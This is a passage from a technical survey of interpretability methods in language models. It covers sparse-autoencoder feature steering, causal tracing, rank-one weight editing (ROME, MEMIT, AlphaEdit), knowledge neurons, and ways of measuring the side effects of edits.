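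Experiments on language models also suggest that removing features can change behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues, who used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for matching text) in its programs. None of the methods compared was better at both preventing the expressions and preserving the model's other abilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed nine features active on nearly every prompt of a word-classification task. Accuracy on questions that the model had previously answered correctly fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The researchers put the reconstruction error back each time, so it cannot explain the difference.

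Later experiments cast doubt on how much of this success depends on what an SAE learns. In work cited by Hoang and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder or decoder of some SAEs at random values. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones at editing facts and at classifying texts from a few features. A successful removal therefore shows that the chosen features carried the relevant information, but it is weaker evidence that training had divided the activation into natural units. This matters to anyone who treats the features as an explanation, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a fairer classifier.

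### One feature at different strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering its feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one cell of a larger grid, which has columns for different strengths and rows for a single feature, several features together and random directions.

Researchers studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model disclaims having thoughts or feelings, and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while adding the feature's direction at five strengths, and collected 96 answers at each. For comparison, the average length of an activation at the feature's layer is about 1,577.

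| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature up produced fewer disclaimers, although its label suggested there would be more. At +500 the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination." The label describes texts in which the feature is active at ordinary levels, and steering had pushed the activation well beyond those levels.

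Many of the steered answers were poor. An automatic check for repeated words and very short answers found no problems at +500, but word variety was less than half its level without steering. Only 12 of the 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-token phrase, compared with 89 without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the change of voice is real but the new voice is fully coherent in only a minority of answers.

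Turning down a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner results. At a strength of −200, the answers were almost as varied as before, but the share with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, and the share in which the model mostly called itself "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Most answers therefore contained both "we" and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer.

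Two other Qwen features help distinguish changed behaviour from breakdown. Steering with one, active on texts about humans and art, made philosophical vocabulary steadily more common up to a strength of +500. The other, active on metaphysical questions, made it rarer at +1,000, but 88.9 per cent of those answers were word loops or nonsense. A search through the 50 features most associated with the model's introspective style found no further coherent change of voice. Such changes may be uncommon, although on Qwen the strengths that altered the style usually also damaged the text, which would have hidden any others.

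### Features that are damaging together

Steering with several features at once adds the sum of their directions:

new activation = h + c × (d_1 + d_2 + d_3)

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the Qwen disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. With any one suppressed at −500, the model could still write a soup recipe, explain how an engine works and describe changing a tyre. Suppressing all three at −500 often produced text with the form of an answer but little of the content. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave quantities such as "Vc. 100+".

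This comparison exaggerates the effect of the combination, because the joint edit added the sum of the three directions, a vector of length 955, while each single edit added one of length 500. Each feature alone also broke the explanation of the engine at −1,000.

The researchers therefore compared edits of similar length, including additions in 50 random directions. They counted completions with placeholder codes like those in the recipe. They also tested five other groups of three features that are active on ordinary tasks but have no special connection to the model's introspective style.

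| Edit | Length of added vector | Completions with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| Philosophy, disclaimer and wonder | 955 | 7 of 72 |
| Random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other groups of three | about 955 | 0 of 360 |

The first three edits also changed the length and angle of the activation by almost the same amount, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the placeholder codes. But random directions still reduced the variety of words by about a third, as much as suppressing the philosophy feature did. The other groups of three produced loops or other obvious breakdowns in 8.3 to 54.2 per cent of completions, compared with 4.2 per cent for the original three. Removing three useful features at this strength is generally harmful, and the only evidence that the original three have a special joint role is seven completions.

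The results from Gemma are stronger evidence that a steering vector's direction matters. Amplifying three of its features together at +200 produced broken text in 58.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 1.7 per cent for random vectors of the same length. Steering with one of the three at +200 caused no breakdowns, although that vector was shorter. Feature edits that have been tested separately therefore still need to be tested in combination.

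### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every feature at many strengths is expensive, so Duan tried to predict which features would have few side effects without steering them first. For 300 features in each of four language models, Duan added the feature's direction at the last token of many texts and measured two things:

stability = average of |cosine between the effect on one text and the average effect|

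side effects = number of later features that change by more than 0.05 / size of the change in the output

Stability is close to 1 if the feature pushes the output along the same line in every text. Duan then fitted a regression to predict these measurements from properties that can be computed without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours', which other features are often active with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output tokens. These properties predicted the measurements better than the feature's frequency or typical activation.

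Duan tested the forecasts by ranking features that the regression had not seen, then steering with the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones on new texts.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Side effects: predicted clean | Side effects: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
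| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The forecasts worked on both measures only for GPT-2. For Pythia they identified more stable features, and for Llama they identified features with about a quarter fewer side effects. Gemma's side effects differed only slightly, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. The most useful property was how crowded the feature's neighbourhood was in GPT-2, and the feature's direct effect on output tokens in Llama. A forecast that works for one model therefore needs new measurements before anyone can use it for another.

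These results come from weak steering, in which Duan added each direction with a strength of 1 at a single token. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features the regression had predicted to be clean kept their advantage in stability but lost much of their advantage in side effects. Counting changes in later features is also an indirect measure, which would not show, for example, that an anti-abortion feature changes answers about immigration.

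### Whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts

Stability was much lower in the two larger models, even for the features that Duan's method favoured. Hoang and colleagues examined the problem in more detail in July 2026, using three types of SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In contexts where a feature was active, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Both runs used the reconstruction, so its error did not affect the difference.

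Features can play different roles. A feature for Paris might carry the same information whether the text is about capitals or holidays. Another feature might help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is. To play that role consistently, the second feature must affect the output differently for different words, because copying "apple" and copying "car" make different tokens more likely.

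Of 239 features associated with copying, applying rules from the prompt and similar tasks, only three had effects that pointed in one consistent direction. Features associated with which country a city is in were more orderly. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14 and 36 per cent of them had effects that varied within a small number of directions, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough contexts to judge had effects in a single direction. Removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another. The exact shares depend on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose and on at most 64 contexts per feature, but a single direction was rare in all three types of SAE.

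A feature can lose its apparent role when the kind of text changes. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A test limited to chat prompts would not have revealed that failure.

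## Editing weights where a fact was located

Steering is temporary, so correcting a fact permanently means changing weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Many researchers therefore use an approach called locate-then-edit, in which they look for the component that holds the fact and then change its weights. The extracted explanation is a claim about where the fact is held, such as "feed-forward blocks in the middle layers hold the Space Needle's city", and the edit replaces Seattle with another city there.

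Editing weights where a fact was located is meant to change every answer that depends on the fact and leave other facts alone. The method assumes that the network retrieves the fact from one place, that the search finds that place, and that it is also the best place to make the change. Experiments since 2023 have cast serious doubt on the third assumption.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the usual search method. It runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the network should continue with "Seattle".

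1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally. A program records all the activations and the probability P of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The network loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to P*.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again but resets the activation at one token and layer to its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual and give "Seattle" a probability of P_restored.

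The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P_restored − P*

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide this by P − P*, so that 1 means full recovery. In their Space Needle example, P is 0.923 and P* is 0.001. If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring activations helped most in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the network makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average.

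The residual stream at that token contains the outputs of many blocks, so the researchers also restored attention and feed-forward outputs separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single block had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a subject's name and add facts about the subject to the stream, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

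Individual facts can depart from this pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one, "Electric". The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the prompt's wording, so tracing may not give an editor a single layer to edit. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

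### The rank-one edit

A feed-forward block has two tables of weights. The first, followed by a non-linear function, converts the residual stream into a list of neuron activations k. The second, W, converts k into the block's output, v = W × k. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which the key k identifies a subject and the value v contains facts about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they need a new table Ŵ that returns a chosen value v* for the Space Needle's key k* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

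The derivation starts from the keys and values that the block already stores, arranged as the columns of K and V. It assumes that training has found the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. The new table should minimise the same error while satisfying Ŵk* = v*. Lagrange's method handles the constraint by adding a term with an unknown vector Λ:

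½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W removes V Kᵀ. With C = K Kᵀ, this leaves

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ

and therefore, because C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Substituting this into Ŵk* = v* gives the unknown vector:

Λ = (v* − W k*) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the value the block currently returns. The change to W is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. This product is called a rank-one matrix, which gives Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) its name. C measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction, and C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions they use little. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so the researchers estimate C from the keys that occur when the model processes Wikipedia text.

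For example, let W be (2, 1) and let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, which means that the stored keys use the first direction more. For k* = (1, 1), the block returns 3 and the editor wants 0. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), Λ is −3 / 1.25 = −2.4, and the change to W is (−0.6, −2.4). The new W is (1.4, −1.4), which returns 0 for k*. The heavily used first weight changes much less than the second, but the output for the key (0, 1) still changes from 1 to −1.4. The formula therefore limits damage to other facts but doesn't prevent it.

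The program computes k* by averaging the key at the subject's last token over texts that put different random passages before the subject's name. It finds v* by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the network answer "Paris" when that vector replaces the block's output at the same token. A penalty discourages changes to how the network continues "The Space Needle is a".

To find v*, the program searches for any vector that produces the new answer, rather than finding "Seattle" in the old value and swapping it for "Paris". Such a vector may also exist at a layer that never held the fact, so a successful edit does not by itself prove that the edited layer held it.

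Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of facts paired with false replacements. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing made the false answer more probable than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement made the false answer more probable in 87.9 per cent of paraphrased prompts, but the true answer was more probable in only 40.4 per cent of cases for similar subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

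Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where the average tracing effect was largest. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Friedman and Song used to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the change to each layer as

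Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R contains the gaps between the wanted and current values. The update is a compromise between new and old facts, so the new keys may not return exactly the wanted values. If MEMIT edits four layers, the first edit is meant to close a quarter of the gap, the second a third of what remains, the third half of what is then left, and the last all of the rest. The program recalculates the keys and the gap after each layer because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

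### Tracing effects and edit success

In GPT-2 XL, the tracing and editing results matched when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether they also match for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If location matters, ROME should have trouble changing those facts by editing layers within that range.

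The main measure of success was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. The researchers edited the facts at layer 6, ROME's default, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. They then compared each score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero.

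They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 per cent of the variation. However, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so the high R² for the choice of layer probably reflects mainly the failures at the last layer. At the other layers nearly all edits succeeded, which left little variation for any measure to predict.

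But this doesn't explain away the result. It also held when success was measured on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and it held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

Hase and colleagues then asked whether inserting a false fact was the wrong editing task to compare with tracing. They tried four variants of the task, shown here with their example of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

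| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer from the corrupted run |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | With added noise | Make "Spain" more likely |

They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in editing success on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing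 an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

The erasure result is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help someone delete it. A possible explanation is that the residual stream is a sum, so an edit can outweigh a contribution without changing it. For example, if layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the score for "Spain" and an edit at layer 6 adds 6 to the score for "Sweden", the answer changes to "Sweden" even though layers 16 to 20 still add 4 to "Spain".

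Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the point where information enters the residual stream should matter. They tested only short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion weights.

### Choosing a layer after the negative result

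Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work focused mainly on the link between localisation and editing, and later studies have started from their negative result. Editing practice has changed less, and *Moir* (2026) introduces a new editing method but still selects the group of layers with the largest total tracing effect.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer to find the best one. In GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, editing every fact at one fixed layer usually worked almost as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. The best fixed layer depended mostly on the model and little on the dataset. This fits the earlier finding that the choice of layer matters a great deal, while the tracing result for a particular fact hardly matters.

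The fixed layer did worst on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, but it still beat the layer that causal tracing selected. The table gives the accuracy of the edited answers.

| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer selected by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut. For each layer they compute

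score = sum over facts of (gradient for the old answer · gradient for the new answer)

and edit the layer with the highest score. A gradient here shows how small changes to that layer's weights would affect the loss on an answer. On GPT-2 XL, this beat causal tracing in nearly every comparison, but it raised the overall score by only 1.9 per cent on average. Causal tracing in turn did better than choosing layers at random. Averaged over many facts, tracing therefore still gives some guidance about which layer of a model to edit.

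How well tracing predicts where edits will succeed varies between models. Park and Jo studied language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation across layers between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the low figure for Dream. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

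More favourable evidence comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. Like the original comparison in GPT-2 XL, this one uses averages over facts.

Some knowledge may not have a single location. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that a model can express as a formula, a description or a worked instance. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15. The method therefore edits the two groups of layers separately.

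### Random attention heads that work as well

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as proof that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthfulness. They started from a method by Li and colleagues that makes a model more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

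The model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads. For each one, Wang and Veitch trained a simple classifier to distinguish true from false answers using the head's activations. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They treated the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers as the location of truthfulness.

Li and colleagues edit each head by adding a vector to its output, the difference between the head's mean activations on true and false answers. This edit worked much better at the 16 selected heads than at random groups of 16, where it often had no noticeable effect. The comparison is weaker evidence for the location than it looks, because the same activations determine both which heads the method selects and which vectors it adds. If a head's activations are similar for true and false answers, its vector is noisy, so the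 edit may fail there even if a better one would succeed.

A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch searched for it by training the following change to the residual stream in each layer:

new stream = old stream + (a · o) × sum over heads h of (W_h × b_h)

Here o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that converts head h's output into a contribution to the stream. Training rewards the model for preferring true answers to false ones. It sets the vectors b_h, which determine what to add, and a, which determines how strongly to add it. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers keep b_h at zero for all the others.

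The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training without any restriction on heads. But the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though Li and colleagues' edit had mostly failed at those same heads. By the usual standard, the result at the selected heads would be very strong evidence that truthfulness is located there, but the results at random heads undermine that inference.

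Sixteen heads might give an editor too much freedom, so the researchers repeated the search on 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of them, the edit worked as well as unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may carry information about which answers are true without having any special control over what the model writes. The single-head result also has a weakness, because an edit that adds its vector through one head can still use information from the other 31 heads in the layer through the strength a · o. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one model.

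### How much a successful edit proves

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same edit would succeed in the wrong place:

strength = P(edit works if the behaviour is located there) / P(edit works if it is located elsewhere)

Edits worked at five of the 24 random heads, or about 21 per cent. Even if an edit at the right head were certain to work, the ratio of its success rate to the random rate could be no higher than about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that a successful edit gives no evidence of where the fact was held. The ratio is much closer to 1 for groups of 16 heads, and it is also close to 1 for ROME on GPT-J, where edits succeeded at almost every layer. Getting the model to place the Space Needle in Paris by editing layer 6 is therefore almost no help in determining whether layer 6 held the fact.

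A successful edit is evidence that the fact was located correctly when comparable edits elsewhere fail. Testing this means editing other locations with the same method, the same number of weights and the same effort to find the best edit. Hase and colleagues point out that many earlier studies checked a location by editing it, without showing that edits elsewhere would work less well.

They also defend causal tracing by arguing that a trace can be correct and still be a poor guide to editing, because where a fact is stored and where best to intervene are different questions. Tracing is used to find where activations carry a fact during a run, which doesn't settle which weights to change to get a different answer.

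"Located" can mean at least three things. A classifier may be able to read the fact from a component's activations, changing those activations may alter the answer, or changing the component's weights may alter the answer while leaving unrelated answers mostly unchanged. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Most direct comparisons so far, including those by Hase and colleagues and by Park and Jo, concern the second and third meanings. Researchers know much less about how either relates to the first, and they have yet to measure all three rigorously on the same facts.

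The defence is sound, but if where a fact is stored and where best to change it are separate questions, an explanation that locates the fact doesn't give editors the guidance they wanted on where to change it.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looks for facts in individual neurons. It scores each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by how much it contributes to predicting the right word in a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and calls the highest-scoring ones the fact's "knowledge neurons". Turning these neurons up strengthened the model's expression of the fact, and turning them down weakened it. In preliminary case studies, the researchers also changed the corresponding weights to update facts and erase relations.

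These edits transferred poorly to GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues ran the method on CounterFact, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent without an edit. The method was developed for BERT, which fills in blanks, so this result is weaker evidence about whether it works on that model.

The same scoring method also finds neurons for grammatical patterns, such as whether a noun takes "this" or "these". Suppressing those neurons shifts the words' probabilities but rarely changes which word is more likely. High-scoring neurons can therefore influence a prediction without storing facts that someone can rewrite.

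### Editing the lookup step

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirm that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the type of localisation used. Earlier research suggests that some feed-forward blocks look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream, and that later components extract the fact needed for the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing favours the later components because it scores components by their effect on the final answer. Editing these may change the answer to one form of question but leave the old fact in the residual stream, where the model can still retrieve it to answer another form of question.

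The researchers tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then assigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport by fine-tuning only the feed-forward blocks in those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, random components and the whole model. In most cases, the selected and random sets had the same number of weights.

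The training prompts had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Only the edits to the lookup stage carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful extent. Models with those edits gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else.

In a second test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked them about the other half. If an edit has only hidden the facts, this retraining can bring them back. Models edited at the locations found by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten answers, while those edited at the lookup stage recovered about 20 per cent. Consistent with this, classifiers could still identify the old sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing.

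This is better evidence for a location than a successful edit alone, because the same training worked less well in other locations. It doesn't contradict the results for random heads, since Wang and Veitch did not test whether their edits survived retraining. There may be more places where an edit can change an answer than places where it can remove the information behind it.

The advantage did not hold when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf; editing most locations then worked about equally well. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup stage also carried over best to paraphrases and multiple-choice questions, but the methods could not be compared by retraining because none of the models relearned the facts. The classifiers used to find the lookup stage needed a small set of possible answers, so for CounterFact the researchers had to trace manually which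 feed-forward blocks supplied the extraction components.

### Networks with known storage locations

None of these experiments could check whether a location was correct, because nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a given fact. Using one localisation method to define the right answer is circular, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, since a second method can then only be compared with the first. *LACUNA* avoids this by choosing which weights will store certain knowledge before training the model on it. Researchers can then test whether methods for removing knowledge target those weights.

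Such tests can show which localisation methods find the right weights. But even when researchers know which weights hold the target knowledge, updating only those weights does not always improve the balance between removing that knowledge and keeping everything else. A model that had to store facts in assigned weights may also organise them more neatly than one that learned them freely, so a method that works on the first could fail on the second.

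## Side effects of editing weights

Even when researchers know which weights hold a fact, changing them can affect other answers, because a network uses the same weights for many facts. An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris may fail to update other answers that depend on its location. It may also change the model's answers about other buildings. Thousands of such edits together may make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

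### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers usually give an edit three scores. If f is the model before the edit, f′ the model after it and y* the new answer, then

reliability = share of edited prompts x for which f′(x) = y*

generality = share of reworded prompts x for which f′(x) = y*

locality = share of unrelated prompts x for which f′(x) = f(x)

Locality requires the model to keep its old answers to questions unrelated to the edit, whether or not those answers were true. A model that wrongly placed the Colosseum in Milan before an unrelated edit should still do so afterwards.

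This version of locality checks only the model's top answer. A broader measure compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit, p and p′, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL shift = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / p′(v))

Locality and KL shift can disagree in either direction. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.9 and "Dutch" 0.1, and an edit to another fact changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The top answer is still "French", so locality is perfect, but the KL shift is 0.29. If the probabilities instead go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top answer changes to "Dutch", but the KL shift is only 0.0008.

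Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, report both measures after making 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The model kept 15.8 per cent of its answers to unrelated prompts with the AlphaEdit method and 6.4 per cent with UltraEdit. However, UltraEdit did slightly better on KL shift, at 4.52 compared with 4.81, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods.

Counting unchanged answers may also fail to distinguish between methods. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited moral judgements, such as by changing the word that a model associates with cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Every method they compared got the same locality score, so they measured the average change in probability instead. This average was at most 0.0027 for any method, but the measure can hide large relative changes. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 becomes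 ten times as likely, but its probability changes by only 0.0009.

The choice of unrelated prompts also matters. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edit weights to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. They measure the KL shift on random text and test other contexts that call for the same words as the suppressed passage, where damage is more likely.

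### Why a rank-one edit leaks

The rank-one update derived in the previous section makes the block return v* for the edited key k*. For any other key k, it changes the block's output by

change at k = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the change the editor wanted at k*, and the fraction is the share of that change that also occurs at k. If C is the identity matrix, k* is (1, 0) and a neighbouring fact has the key (0.8, 0.6), the share is 0.8. An edit that raises one of the block's outputs by 10 for the edited fact therefore raises it by 8 for the neighbouring fact.

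The covariance term C can reduce the unintended change to the neighbour. Suppose that the neighbour's key, n = (0.8, 0.6), is common in the text used to estimate C, so that C = I + 9nnᵀ. The neighbour's change falls to 0.19 times the intended amount. But a third fact with the key (0, 1), which the first version of the edit left alone, now changes by −1.02 times the intended amount, because the covariance term moves most of the unintended change into a direction that is rare in the sample.

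AlphaEdit goes further and requires the update to have no effect on the protected keys. It does this by projecting the update onto their null space, which contains only directions orthogonal to those keys.

| Treatment of the neighbour | Share at (1, 0), the edited key | Share at (0.8, 0.6), the neighbour | Share at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special weight (C is the identity) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
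| Common in the sample behind C | 1 | 0.19 | −1.02 |
| Fully protected by a null-space constraint | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that these methods minimise versions of the same quantity:

λ₁ × (squared error on new facts) + λ₂ × (squared error on old facts)

As λ₁ grows without limit, the solution fits every new fact exactly, as ROME does. As λ₂ grows without limit, it satisfies AlphaEdit's constraint. MEMIT lies between these two limits.

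A null-space constraint protects only the keys in its sample, and it allows edits only in directions that those keys don't use. In the two-dimensional example, protecting a second independent key would rule out every edit. In a large sample of real text, the keys may use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats directions whose use falls below a threshold as free, which makes the protection approximate.

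Neither method can separate two facts that share a key. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at "Needle" cannot depend on later words. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore produce the same key at that token, and the edit applies in full to both. To keep the answer about the designer, the editor has to find a v* that changes only the location.

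### Consequences that do not follow

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and a list of towers in Paris should include it. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. The rank-one formula is not designed to produce them. For example, a question about towers in Paris does not mention the Space Needle, so the edited key never occurs in the prompt.

Some edits don't carry over even to a reworded prompt. Ripa and Davies edited GPT-2 XL's judgements of 1,200 specific actions, 300 for each of four ethical theories. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new judgement almost every time on the original prompt. The score fell to 0.79 when they changed the verb, for example from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies", and to 0.27 when they reworded the action. An edited model could therefore associate "creativity" with cheating on an exam but still associate "dishonesty"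 with bending the rules during one.

Fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.93 and 0.86 on the same two tests. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgements may be more widely distributed in the model than facts. They also give a simpler explanation for the low score on reworded actions: ROME ties the edit to the words for the action, and rewording removes those words.

Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) ran a harder test with medical images. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, they corrected models that answer questions about scans. Their benchmark, M3Bench, has 16,276 questions. In one test, they corrected the model on an image with a single finding, such as fluid around a lung, then tested it on images that showed the same finding alongside others.

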